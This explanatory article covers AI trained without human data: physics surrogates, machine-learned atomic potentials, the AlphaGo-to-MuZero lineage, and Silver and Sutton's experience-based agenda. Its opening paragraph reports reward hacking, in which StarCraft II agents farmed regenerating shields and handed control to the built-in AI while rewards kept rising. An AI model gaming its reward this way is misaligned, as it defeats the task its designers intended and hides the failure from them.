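Rewards can have faults too. In a set of battles based on the video game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of these units had shields that recover over time, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged the units again instead of destroying them. In other experiments with the same battles, the agents learned to leave the area where they had control. StarCraft's built-in program then took over their units and fought quite well. Rewards rose as they would in successful training, and the researchers noticed the problem only when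 they watched the agents play.

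## Scientific models trained on simulation data

Simulations of stars, fluids and materials are often so slow that scientists can run only a few of them. A surrogate model is a neural network that learns to approximate their output in much less time. Its training examples come from equations instead of human writing, so it reproduces any errors in those equations and adds its own.

### How a network replaces a solver

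A solver is a program that applies the equations in small steps. Take a metal rod divided into five sections, with temperatures of 0, 0, 100, 0 and 0 degrees. In a very simple solver, each section's temperature changes at every step by

0.25 × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × its own temperature).

The middle section cools by 50 degrees and the two beside it each warm by 25, so the next state is 0, 25, 50, 25, 0. Research solvers similarly update several quantities, such as pressure and velocity, across millions of cells.

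Building a surrogate takes three steps:

1. Researchers run the solver from many starting states and store the results at regular intervals.
2. A network receives one or more stored states and learns to predict the next one. For the rod, it would learn to output the changes 0, 25, −50, 25 and 0.
3. To make a forecast, the network predicts the next state, takes that prediction as its new input, and continues.

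The network saves time mainly because it covers the interval between two stored states in one step, while a solver may need many small ones. Surrogates for atomic simulations instead learn to predict energies and forces, which an ordinary program then uses to move the atoms.

### Two sources of error

A surrogate's error against reality has two parts:

model − reality = (model − simulation) + (simulation − reality).

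Suppose a mineral has a measured density of 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre, the simulation gives 3.1 and the surrogate gives 3.2. The total error is 0.2, and better training can remove only the 0.1 that comes from the surrogate. If the surrogate instead gave 3.0, its error would happen to cancel the simulation's, and training it to match the simulation more closely would make it less accurate.

The first part tends to grow during a forecast, because every prediction starts from the errors in the one before. In a simple model of this, each step multiplies the existing error by λ and adds a new error of 0.001:

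| λ | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 3.0 |

Heat flow is like the first row because temperature differences fade, while turbulence is more like the last row because small disturbances grow. Even a perfect solver's prediction of a turbulent flow would drift away from the true flow if its starting data were slightly wrong, so researchers also check whether a surrogate reproduces the overall statistics, such as how much energy is in large and small swirls.

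### Walrus and GPhyT

Until recently, researchers usually trained a separate surrogate for each physical system. In *Walrus*, McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026) instead trained one network with 1.3 billion weights on 19 simulated scenarios, including sound waves, exploding stars and flowing liquids. The network receives the last few states of a system, but not the equations that apply. It infers from those states how the system behaves and predicts the change to the next state. Training skips a random number of stored states, so the network must also infer how much time passes between the states it receives.

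Walrus processes its input in square or cubic patches, and the patch boundaries can leave a faint grid in the output that grows stronger with each step. McCabe and colleagues therefore shift the data by a random distance before every step and shift it back afterwards, so the errors partly cancel. This reduced the number of scenarios with unstable long forecasts from ten to three.

The researchers then trained Walrus further on each scenario and measured its errors. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average value everywhere:

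| Simulated system | One step | Average over steps 1–20 | Average over steps 21–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water on a planet | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Turbulent gas with gravity and cooling | 0.047 | 0.289 | 0.620 |
| Supernova | 0.246 | 0.667 | 1.096 |
| Magnetised fluid | 0.058 | 0.649 | 1.226 |

Walrus did better than three earlier general models on every new task in the study. Two of these tasks show why surrogates are attractive. The original simulation of a neutron star merger's aftermath took roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time, and that of a giant star's outer layers took roughly ten million. The merger task also shows the risk of using a surrogate, because Walrus captured the overall motion but gave wrong amounts for the heavy elements produced, which may be what an astronomer wants to know.

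GPhyT, which Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, learned from 1.8 terabytes of simulations in seven datasets. Its network predicts how fast each quantity is changing, and a standard formula does the rest:

next state = current state + time step × predicted rate of change.

When predicting a single step, GPhyT's typical error was about a seventh of the next-best model's. Over 24 steps, errors built up in every model the researchers tested, and an older model, Poseidon, became slightly more accurate than GPhyT towards the end. GPhyT also produced plausible forecasts for two kinds of flow missing from its training data, though with much larger errors. Wiesner and colleagues say that no current model can replace numerical solvers, and that accuracy and stability would have to improve by orders of magnitude for practical engineering.

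### From simulated to laboratory turbulence

Both models learned only from simulations, so good scores on other simulations say nothing about the second part of the error. Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, tested Walrus on a case where simulation and experiment are known to disagree. When a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one, fingers of each push into the other and a turbulent mixed layer forms. Its thickness h eventually grows roughly as

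h = αAgt²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is time and A is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. Most laboratory experiments find that α is about 0.06 to 0.07, but idealised simulations give 0.02 to 0.03.

The leading explanation is that the simulations start with only small ripples between the fluids. In the laboratory, pulling out the sliding barrier between the fluids also creates large disturbances, which speed up the mixing. Another explanation is that the simulated fluids diffuse into each other too easily.

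The researchers trained a version of Walrus, which had not previously been trained on this instability, on six two-dimensional samples from idealised simulations. They then started its forecast from the first few frames of a laboratory recording. Later in the forecast, α entered the laboratory range, near 0.07. A version trained on three-dimensional simulations and started from simulated frames produced an α of 0.02, in line with the simulations. This suggests that the starting conditions cause much of the disagreement.

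The result is impressive but narrow, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues claim a match only for the late growth rate, not for the detailed flow or the early stages. The real frames also gave Walrus the large disturbances that the simulations lacked. α is sensitive to errors in the layer's growth speed because it depends on the square of that speed. If Walrus overestimated the speed by 10% at a given thickness, α would be 21% too high.

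### Tests across different regimes

A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five model designs, including GPhyT but not Walrus, on eight kinds of physical behaviour. They took 60,000 measurements, varying the training mixture, the complexity of the starting state and how much the system changes between frames. They concluded that the models are "conditional rather than universal generalists".

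Even under conditions that matched the training, relative errors ranged from a median of 0.011 for one equation to 1.33 in the worst case, for waves. A low first-step error also did not guarantee an accurate forecast. DPOT, the design with the lowest average first-step error, had an average error over ten steps 4.3 times as large, compared with only 2.1 times for Poseidon, which had the highest first-step error.

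Outside the training range, error rose most when the system changed faster or slower between frames than it had in training. The error grew 1.9 times in the median case and 4.8 times on average, while unfamiliar starting states multiplied the median error by only 1.3. Earlier training on other simulations did not reliably help, and it made results worse for 37.5% of the combinations of design and equation. For GPhyT, it raised the error by 64% on one equation and lowered it by 20% on another.

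These findings are compatible with the laboratory result. Walrus had already trained on the same instability, and the main change was the starting state, which Chu and colleagues found to be the least harmful change. Concluding that Walrus can predict any laboratory flow would be a much bigger step.

Some of Walrus's developers reported a further difficulty in *Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Walrus first on simulated water flow past a cylinder, then on real measurements of the same flow. With its usual input scaling, Walrus failed to learn the real flow and predicted almost no motion. Training worked after the researchers scaled every example by the same amount.

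Each stage of training made the network less accurate on data it had learned earlier. After 20 rounds of training on the simulated cylinder, the one-step error on one of Walrus's original wave datasets was 35 times as high, though it had started near zero. On another, it rose from 0.04 to 0.40, while the error for magnetised fluids rose by only 7%. Accuracy fell most on data that change a lot between frames and that the network represents similarly to the cylinder flow. Training on the real flow then raised the error on the simulated cylinder from 0.045 to 0.377.

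Making simulations just 1% of the examples in the second stage prevented more than 65% of this last loss of accuracy. Real data can correct a surrogate for one experiment, but a laboratory that adapts Walrus this way can't assume that the model still works for anything else.

### Forces between atoms

Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy of a group of atoms from the density of their electrons, which takes far less computation than solving the full quantum equations. Nobody knows an exact usable formula for one part of this energy, so physicists choose an approximation, called a functional. The most common one for materials is PBE.

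DFT is still too slow for long simulations of many atoms. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that receives the type and position of each atom and predicts the energy E that DFT would give. Most potentials then obtain the force on each atom from

F = −dE/dx,

which means that the atom is pushed in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. A program moves all the atoms slightly, asks the network for new forces and repeats. With steps of a millionth of a nanosecond, a simulation of 50 trillionths of a second takes 50,000 steps.

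A network can predict energies well and still get other properties badly wrong. Suppose the true energy is x²/2, which gives a stiffness of 1, and the network's prediction adds a ripple of 0.001 × sin(50x). The energy error never exceeds 0.001. The force depends on the slope of the energy, so its error can reach 0.05. The stiffness depends on how fast that slope changes, so its error can reach 2.5, more than twice the true value.

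### Minerals in UniFFBench

Researchers usually test potentials against more DFT calculations. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) instead compared them with measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two of the six main models, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed in over 85% of simulations, meaning that the simulation either broke down or gave errors above 100%. Orb and MatterSim completed every simulation. A small energy error at the start did not reliably predict whether a simulation would fail.

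Even the best models had larger density errors than the 2–3% that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable. They also compared the models with DFT on ten minerals, where the average density error against experiment was 5.2% for the models and 2.5% for DFT. A model that reproduced DFT exactly would have had about half the error on these minerals, but ten is a small sample.

The errors in stiffness were much larger. The models' error for calcite's resistance to shearing was 189%, compared with 2% for DFT. Orb, which had completed every simulation, was the worst at predicting stiffness. It predicts forces directly instead of calculating them from an energy. This approach makes simulations stable but may give the wrong change in force when the material deforms.

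Part of the problem is the training data. The models were most accurate for bonds with oxygen, which are common in the main training dataset, and usually less accurate for rare pairs of atoms. That dataset also includes a correction for certain metals only when oxygen or fluorine is present, so a network trained on it learns from two inconsistent sets of energies for the same metals. Much larger datasets made simulations more stable, but two models trained on them still had density errors of 5.3% and 6.9%.

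### Better functionals and calibration

Better training cannot remove the errors of PBE. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that PBE's errors in the energy released when a crystal forms are 50 to 200 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. Recent potentials typically differ from PBE by only tens of meV per atom, so PBE is now often the larger source of error for this property.

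Shinagawa and colleagues trained their potential, PFP v8, partly on calculations with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional than PBE. Each r²SCAN calculation takes about four times as long as one with PBE, so the team ran only three million of them and added 60 million older PBE examples. They labelled each example with the functional that produced it, so the network can learn from both without mixing up their energies. They report an average error of about 130 degrees in melting points, half that of potentials trained on PBE. Most of the team work for the company that sells access to PFP, so independent tests would make the claim more convincing.

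Another approach is to estimate how wrong the theory is likely to be. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, trained five potentials on different functionals or variants of them. They then used reference data, mostly from experiments, for 222 molecules and 44 solids to find the best weighted combination of the five, along with four alternative combinations. If z₀ is the best combination's prediction and z₁ to z₄ are the others, the estimated uncertainty σ is given by

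σ² = (z₁ − z₀)² + (z₂ − z₀)² + (z₃ − z₀)² + (z₄ − z₀)².

For example, if the best combination gives a density of 6.0 and the others give 6.1, 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2, then σ is 0.3.

The team tested this on 21 liquids, although the calibration had used only molecules and solids. The best combination predicted density no more accurately than the best single potential, and both had a typical error of 0.44 grams per cubic centimetre. But predictions with larger estimated uncertainties generally had larger real errors, so a scientist can see which predictions to distrust. A version in which the potentials share most of one network gave nearly the same estimates for liquid gallium with almost no extra computation.

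### Why measurements are still necessary

AlphaZero could become superhuman at chess without checking anything outside the game, because the rules of chess determine who wins. A simulation's equations, however, can leave out something that matters in nature. If they do, a network trained on more simulations learns to reproduce the same error more precisely, and testing it on further simulations will not reveal the error. Mannan and colleagues found that the scores of machine-learned interatomic potentials on a standard test of calculated energies were poorly correlated with their accuracy on measured properties.

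Comparing several theories helps only where they disagree. Kellner and colleagues had to choose five closely related functionals because only those had large enough datasets. If all five share an error, their predictions may agree closely and still be wrong. Wider simulation is also limited by what researchers choose to include. Minerals in UniFFBench contain up to 23 elements, while no structure in the main training dataset has more than nine.

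Measurements can also be wrong. Other researchers consider published measurements unreliable for some of the liquids, including molten salt, on which the calibrated potentials seemed overconfident. Even a good measurement may not show which part of a simulation is wrong. Experiments on turbulent mixing have disagreed with idealised simulations for decades, and researchers still debate how much of the gap comes from the starting conditions and how much from the way the simulations treat diffusion.

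## Human knowledge in the rules, representations and rewards

Walrus learned from equations that physicists worked out, and AlphaZero learned from the rules of games that people invented. Data-free training keeps human examples out of the weight updates, but people still influence the result in other ways, some of which give a system a lot of human knowledge and others very little.

### Seven routes

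1. **The domain and its rules.** Go players use Chinese, Japanese or Korean scoring, which can be ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a program can apply to any position.
2. **The encoding of inputs and actions.** AlphaZero receives a chess position as 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Some of these grids record special information, such as whether castling is still legal. To move, it selects one of 64 squares and one of 73 kinds of movement, which gives 4,672 combinations.
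3. **The network and search method.** Ataraxos has separate networks for arranging and moving its pieces because Sokota and colleagues considered these unrelated tasks that would be awkward for one model to learn.
4. **The reward.** A win in chess is easy to define, but the designers of Atari games decided what earns points and how often. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of precise moves before scoring at all, MuZero scored 0 and the human testers averaged 4,753.
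5. **The distribution of tasks.** Every game of chess starts from the same position, while AlphaProof practised on problems that people had written.
6. **The starting weights.** These may be random or, as in Absolute Zero, come from a model that has already trained on human text.
7. **The selection of settings and final models.** Developers try many versions of a system and keep the ones that work. AlphaGo Zero's developers used an optimisation program to choose the search settings that performed best in self-play, while the developers of Self-Play Pretraining compared settings on natural data.

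The last two routes can carry vastly different amounts of information. If researchers try 1,000 settings and keep the one that works best on human text, their choice conveys at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, about that text. Those bits may be valuable, since a bad learning rate can ruin a training run, but they are too few to hold a language or an encyclopedia, while pretrained weights can hold a great deal of both.

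Changing the encoding can also make little difference. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced AlphaZero's grids of moves with a simple list. Training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost identical.

### Marcus's objection to "tabula rasa"

AlphaGo Zero's developers put the phrase "without Human Knowledge" in the title of their paper and wrote that the program started tabula rasa. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that these claims were overstated. He describes cognition as

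f(a, r, k, e),

where a is a system's built-in algorithms, r is its built-in ways of representing things, k is its built-in knowledge and e is its experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a.

Marcus gives several examples of what DeepMind built in:

- AlphaGo Zero did not learn to use tree search. Programmers wrote the search, as they had for nearly all Go programs of the previous decade.
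- Its network uses convolution, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board. A pattern learned in one corner is therefore easy to recognise in another.
- Programmers supplied the rules and the structure of the board.
- The program exploited the symmetry of Go, in which rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. AlphaZero did not do this in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, and Marcus presumes that human knowledge guided this choice too.

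Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari games, which had no built-in rules, no tree search and no game-specific methods for multiplying its data. Its inputs were the pixels and the score, and its outputs were joystick moves and the fire button. He suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go without success and did not report it. He offers no evidence for this, but argues that if the simpler system could not master Go, AlphaGo Zero's success must come partly from its extra structure.

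Silver and colleagues had already disclosed many of these facts in the AlphaGo Zero paper. They list the rules, the scoring method, the grid and the symmetries as the only domain knowledge the program uses. They let it fill in its own "eyes", the protected empty points that keep a group of stones alive, although all previous programs had a rule against this.

The disagreement is therefore partly about words. "Without human knowledge" is too strong for a program with this list of inputs. But AlphaGo Zero did start from random weights and learn without human games, which is the usual technical meaning of tabula rasa. No learning system can fully meet Marcus's stricter standard. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem to show that *a* can never be zero, because every system needs some initial method of generalising from experience.

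His more important claim is that success at Go does not show the same machinery will work elsewhere. He notes that a person can learn the rules of a new game, play on a board of a different size or try to lose on purpose, while AlphaGo Zero might need retraining from scratch for each. He also predicts that a single system that plays both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems had.

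### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) used the history of AI to argue the opposite. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built their knowledge of the problem into their programs, but in each field, methods that relied more on computation eventually did better. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

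Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan their projects as if it did not. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years, and a team spends a year building in knowledge that makes its program four times as efficient. Four years later, a rival can match that program for the same money without the knowledge.

The first team also benefits from cheaper computation and could stay four times ahead, so this alone does not show that built-in knowledge is a mistake. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on his claim that built-in knowledge eventually stops helping and gets in the way, because it complicates methods and makes them less able to use more computation.

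His examples support his argument less clearly than he suggests. He attributes Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov to massive search, but Deep Blue also used handcrafted features to evaluate positions, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision systems still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are human assumptions about images, though very general ones.

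Sutton and Marcus both think search was essential in Go, but Marcus counts tree search as built-in structure, while Sutton counts search as a general method for using computation. Sutton wants developers to build in only methods of discovery and let the system find everything else. In practice, they disagree about how much game-specific knowledge developers can remove before performance suffers.

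### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs are a good test because each version removed something:

| Program | Human input removed | Main human input remaining | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 version | None | Expert games, handcrafted features, rules, symmetries, search | 3,739 Elo |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games and handcrafted features | Rules, symmetries, board grid, search | 5,185 Elo |
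| AlphaZero | Symmetries and separate search settings for each game | Rules, board and move encodings, search | Beat a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the real position, game results, encodings, search | Equal to AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly stronger in Go |

Playing strength never fell, but the developers changed other things at the same time. The best evidence on the effect of human games is still that AlphaGo Master, which learned from them, was weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

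AlphaZero's win over AlphaGo Zero is harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, and AlphaZero did not do this. But AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, while the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million. The extra games may have made up for the missing knowledge. That would fit Sutton's argument, though it would also mean that the knowledge had reduced the computation needed.

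AlphaZero still needed a little information about each game. Its developers scaled the random noise in the search to the typical number of legal moves, and they counted chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws.

MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules. The search can consider illegal moves, but MuZero quickly learns to give them a low probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the model has learned to keep predicting the same result.

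Knowledge of the rules still shaped MuZero's design. A chess game can end in a draw if a position recurs or if neither side makes progress for a long time, and the pieces on the board do not show whether either has happened. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore gave MuZero the last 100 positions in chess, compared with eight in Go and shogi.

MuZero's search formula needs values between 0 and 1, but Atari scores have no common scale. MuZero rescales the values using the highest and lowest it has found in the current search, so the developers did not have to enter a maximum score for each game.

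MuZero only partly supports Marcus's prediction. The same algorithm played both board games and Atari, and it was given less information about the rules than AlphaZero. But it had to learn a model of the game, which neither earlier system did, and the researchers used different inputs and search lengths for Atari than for board games.

Later programs have also done without some of the structure that Marcus emphasised. DeepNash learned Stratego without tree search, and a version of KataGo reached professional level with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. Sokota and colleagues applied the methods behind Ataraxos to Hanabi and to dou dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game, and set new records in both.

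These results support Sutton on knowledge of particular games, since most of it proved unnecessary. They also support Marcus on general structure, since every program in the AlphaGo series relied on tree search and on a program that enforces the rules.

### Nine systems compared

The same routes apply outside games. The table below combines the first two and leaves out selection, because developers rarely report everything they tried.

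| System | Rules and encoding | Network and search | Reward or target | Tasks | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Game rules, board grids | Convolutional network, tree search | Game result | Standard games | Random |
| MuZero | Rules outside the search, boards or screens | Convolutional network, learned model, tree search | Game result or Atari score | Standard games | Random |
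| Ataraxos | Stratego rules, list of squares | Setup, move and belief networks, search in matches | Game result, penalty for predictable play | Self-generated piece arrangements | Random |
| AlphaGeometry | Geometric rules and a formal language | Language model, symbolic engine | Text of machine-made proofs | Random diagrams | Random |
| MINIMO | Axioms and a proof language | One network, tree search | Valid proofs, difficult conjectures | Its own conjectures | Random |
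| AlphaProof | Lean and its library | Proof network, tree search | Valid, short proofs | Translated human problems | Pretrained on code and mathematics |
| Absolute Zero | Python and three task types | Language model | Correct answers, difficult tasks | Its own programs | Pretrained on human text |
| Self-Play Pretraining | A small programming language | Generator and learner | Prediction of outputs, useful programs | Its own programs | Random |
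| Walrus | Physical equations, grids of values | One network that predicts changes | Next simulated state | 19 simulated scenarios | Random |

Only AlphaProof and Absolute Zero begin with weights trained on human writing. The other systems vary a lot in how much human knowledge they start with. AlphaGeometry's engine contains geometric rules that mathematicians worked out over centuries, while Self-Play Pretraining starts with a few computer instructions.

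A system that invents its own tasks can still depend on people. MINIMO and Absolute Zero both invent their own tasks, but only MINIMO starts from random weights.

### Knowledge of a domain and knowledge about people

Knowledge can come from people without being about them. AlphaGeometry's developers learned from human mathematicians that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles, but this theorem contains no information about what mathematicians want or believe. A system could contain all of Euclid's geometry and still be unable to predict how a person would react to bad news.

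This difference may explain why the network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. Human games contain information about both good moves and the players' habits. By training without those games, AlphaGo Zero learned more about good moves and less about human habits.

A rule book contains very little information about people. A full description of chess might take 5,000 tokens, whereas Olmo 3's base model trained on up to a billion times as many. The rules reveal something about their authors, such as a liking for games with kings and castles, but inferring this doesn't help a network in self-play, because it only has to predict good moves and the winner.

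Training a language model to predict human text strongly encourages it to learn about people. Consider the sentence "She said she was happy for him, but she would not look at him, because she was secretly". To predict "jealous", a model has to connect what the woman said and did with what she probably felt. Human text contains many passages like this. Pretraining on code and mathematics probably teaches less about people, but programmers' comments and textbook explanations are also written for human readers.

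Rewards can also contain knowledge about people. The result of a chess game contains almost none, but J-Zero's judge began as a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A model that learns to satisfy such a judge learns what people like to read, even if a program generates every task. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of the transit system has the same problem, because the designer learns to please its reviewers.

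The total amount of human input is therefore a poor measure of risk for a proposal such as STEM AI. Developers could give a system thousands of theorems and physical laws without teaching it much about people. Pretrained weights are a much greater concern, and the "uh-oh moment" in the Absolute Zero experiments suggests that later training on abstract problems does not reliably remove what a model learned in pretraining.

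## The claim that future AI will learn mainly from its own experience

AlphaZero could generate its own data because a program enforced the rules of chess. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI can learn in a similar way from the world. They predict that agents will improve mainly by acting and observing what happens, and that the data from this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems.

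### The argument from the limits of human data

Silver and Sutton reason in three steps:

1. Human data is running short. Developers have already used most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. Human data cannot teach what no human knows, such as the proof of an unsolved theorem.
3. An agent can generate new experience for as long as it keeps acting, and the experience becomes more advanced as the agent improves.

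They conclude that experience will have to become the main source of new abilities.

According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that public human text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens and that developers will run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. But developers can also train on text that language models write. Microsoft used roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens for its Phi-4 model, and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about ten trillion. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when it is added to human text.

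For the second step, Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and people got past such ideas only by experimenting. This is a good argument that a system needs to test its beliefs against the world, but it does not show that the system should start without human knowledge, since scientists usually study existing theories before they overturn them.

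AlphaProof is their main example of the third step. They write that it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof assistant. They leave out its pretraining and the human problems it practised on. AlphaProof therefore shows that experience can add a lot to human data, but not that experience can replace human data.

### What an experiential agent would do

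Silver and Sutton expect these agents to differ from ordinary language models in four ways:

- They would learn over long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. A language tutor, for example, might follow one student for years and adapt its teaching.
- Their actions and observations would go beyond conversation. A scientific agent might monitor environmental sensors, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm.
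- Their rewards would come from measured consequences. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. Silver and Sutton think that relying on expert judgement limits an agent, because it cannot discover good strategies that the experts underrate.
- They would plan by predicting the results of their own actions. A health assistant might predict how recommending a gym would change the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct its predictions as new measurements arrived. Such agents might also learn to reason in some form other than human language.

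### Rewards that users can adjust

No single measurement would work as the reward for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network could calculate the reward from the user's goal and the available measurements. In symbols,

r = f_w(g, x),

where g is the goal, x is the list of measurements and w is the network's weights. Learning then happens at two levels. The agent learns to earn as much reward as possible, while a second process adjusts w so that the agent's behaviour gets better feedback from the user.

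Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the network gives one point for every 1,000 steps a day. A plan with 25,000 steps and five hours of sleep earns 25 points, while one with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep earns 10. The agent recommends the first plan, and the user reports being exhausted. The network might then give 0.1 points per 1,000 steps plus one point per hour of sleep. The first plan now earns 7.5 points and the second earns 9, so the agent recommends the second. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of independent learning in this way.

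An agent like this would learn among people, so it would not be restricted to formal domains. Silver and Sutton give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although humans are part of that experience. They expect the health assistant to predict its future conversations with the user, and they want agents to notice when their behaviour causes concern or distress. Such an agent needs detailed knowledge of people, which the STEM AI proposal tries to prevent. Its training would also no longer be data-free if it learned from its users' messages.

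### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both authors have since founded companies based on these ideas. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed investment, according to Kahn. Writing for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the investment, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic motor skills to new science, without pretraining or imitation, "in a world built to teach it". This world is presumably a simulation, since Fast AI Jobs lists a job at the company titled *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*.

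Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero in support of the plan. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 after DeepMind stopped training it on human games, but much of that rise came from a better network design.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they work from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. Oak Lab's algorithms are meant to learn while the agent acts, without storing or replaying data. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts.

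Sutton had already outlined a design called OaK, in which every component keeps learning and each weight has its own learned step size, according to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). One obstacle is that neural networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones, as Walrus did when researchers trained it on new flows. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Other parts of the design are less developed. A summary of Sutton's talk by the GitHub user galtay lists "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal" among his categories for progress.

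By October 2026, neither Ineffable nor Oak Lab appeared to have published results that test its plan. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Ineffable as having "grand ambitions and no product". A month later, BetaKit wrote that Oak Lab was still in its earliest stages.

### Whether a simulator is enough

The two companies disagree about where an agent's experience should come from. Ineffable intends to build a world for its agent, while Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton told Sequoia's podcast that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" compared with the real one, and that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds. The Next Web also reports the objection that somebody has to decide what data to generate. That decision brings back the human judgement that Sutton warned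 against in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

The 2025 paper partly supports Sutton's position. In it, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended reality. But they also describe agents that run simulations, and suggest using measurements from a simulator to reward an agent that designs materials. Sutton's design includes a learned model of the world for planning. That model would keep learning from reality, whereas a simulator built in advance keeps its errors until someone corrects them.

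The Swift racing drone successfully combined simulation with real experience, because its developers used real flights to correct the simulator. But people are much harder to simulate than drones, and using language models to simulate them would bring back human data. Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

### Tasks without a cheap verifier

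Most real tasks have no quick and reliable check. Silver and Sutton reply that the world already provides plenty of measurements, including exam results, costs and energy consumption. But these measurements can be slow and noisy.

Suppose some advice lowers a person's resting heart rate by one beat per minute, while the rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of five. If the days vary independently and an agent compares n days with the advice to n days without it, the standard error of the difference is 5√(2/n). The agent therefore needs 200 days of each kind before the effect is twice the standard error. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, played millions of games in three days. A company could speed this up by combining data from thousands of users, but it could not do the same for a goal like reducing global warming, because there is only one climate.

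Current systems also give some reason to doubt this claim. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026), developers have tried hard to make reinforcement learning generalise beyond easily verified tasks, with little success so far. The article also calls continual learning a "huge missing capability" of current agents, which mostly rely on stored text files to remember earlier work. It agrees with Silver and Sutton about what current agents lack, but gives less support to their confidence that experience will soon supply it.

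### Learning from very little feedback

Another objection is that rewards contain very little information. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, estimates that a language model learns about one bit from the final reward of an episode that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

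bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only about 0.08 when p is 1%. Text provides much more. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 25%, each token carries 2 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry 20,000 bits, though many of these may be of little use.

An agent that starts with no prior knowledge may never find its first reward. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row with ten options each time, an agent choosing at random will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

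One reply is that an agent can learn from everything it observes, not just from its rewards. Patel points out that animals learn this way, and that the part of OaK that predicts the results of actions would too. Developers can also start an agent on easier tasks. The Generals.io program, for example, first practised with the enemy base only a few steps away. But people had to design that sequence of tasks, and designing one for all of science and daily life would be far harder.

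### Human text as a starting point

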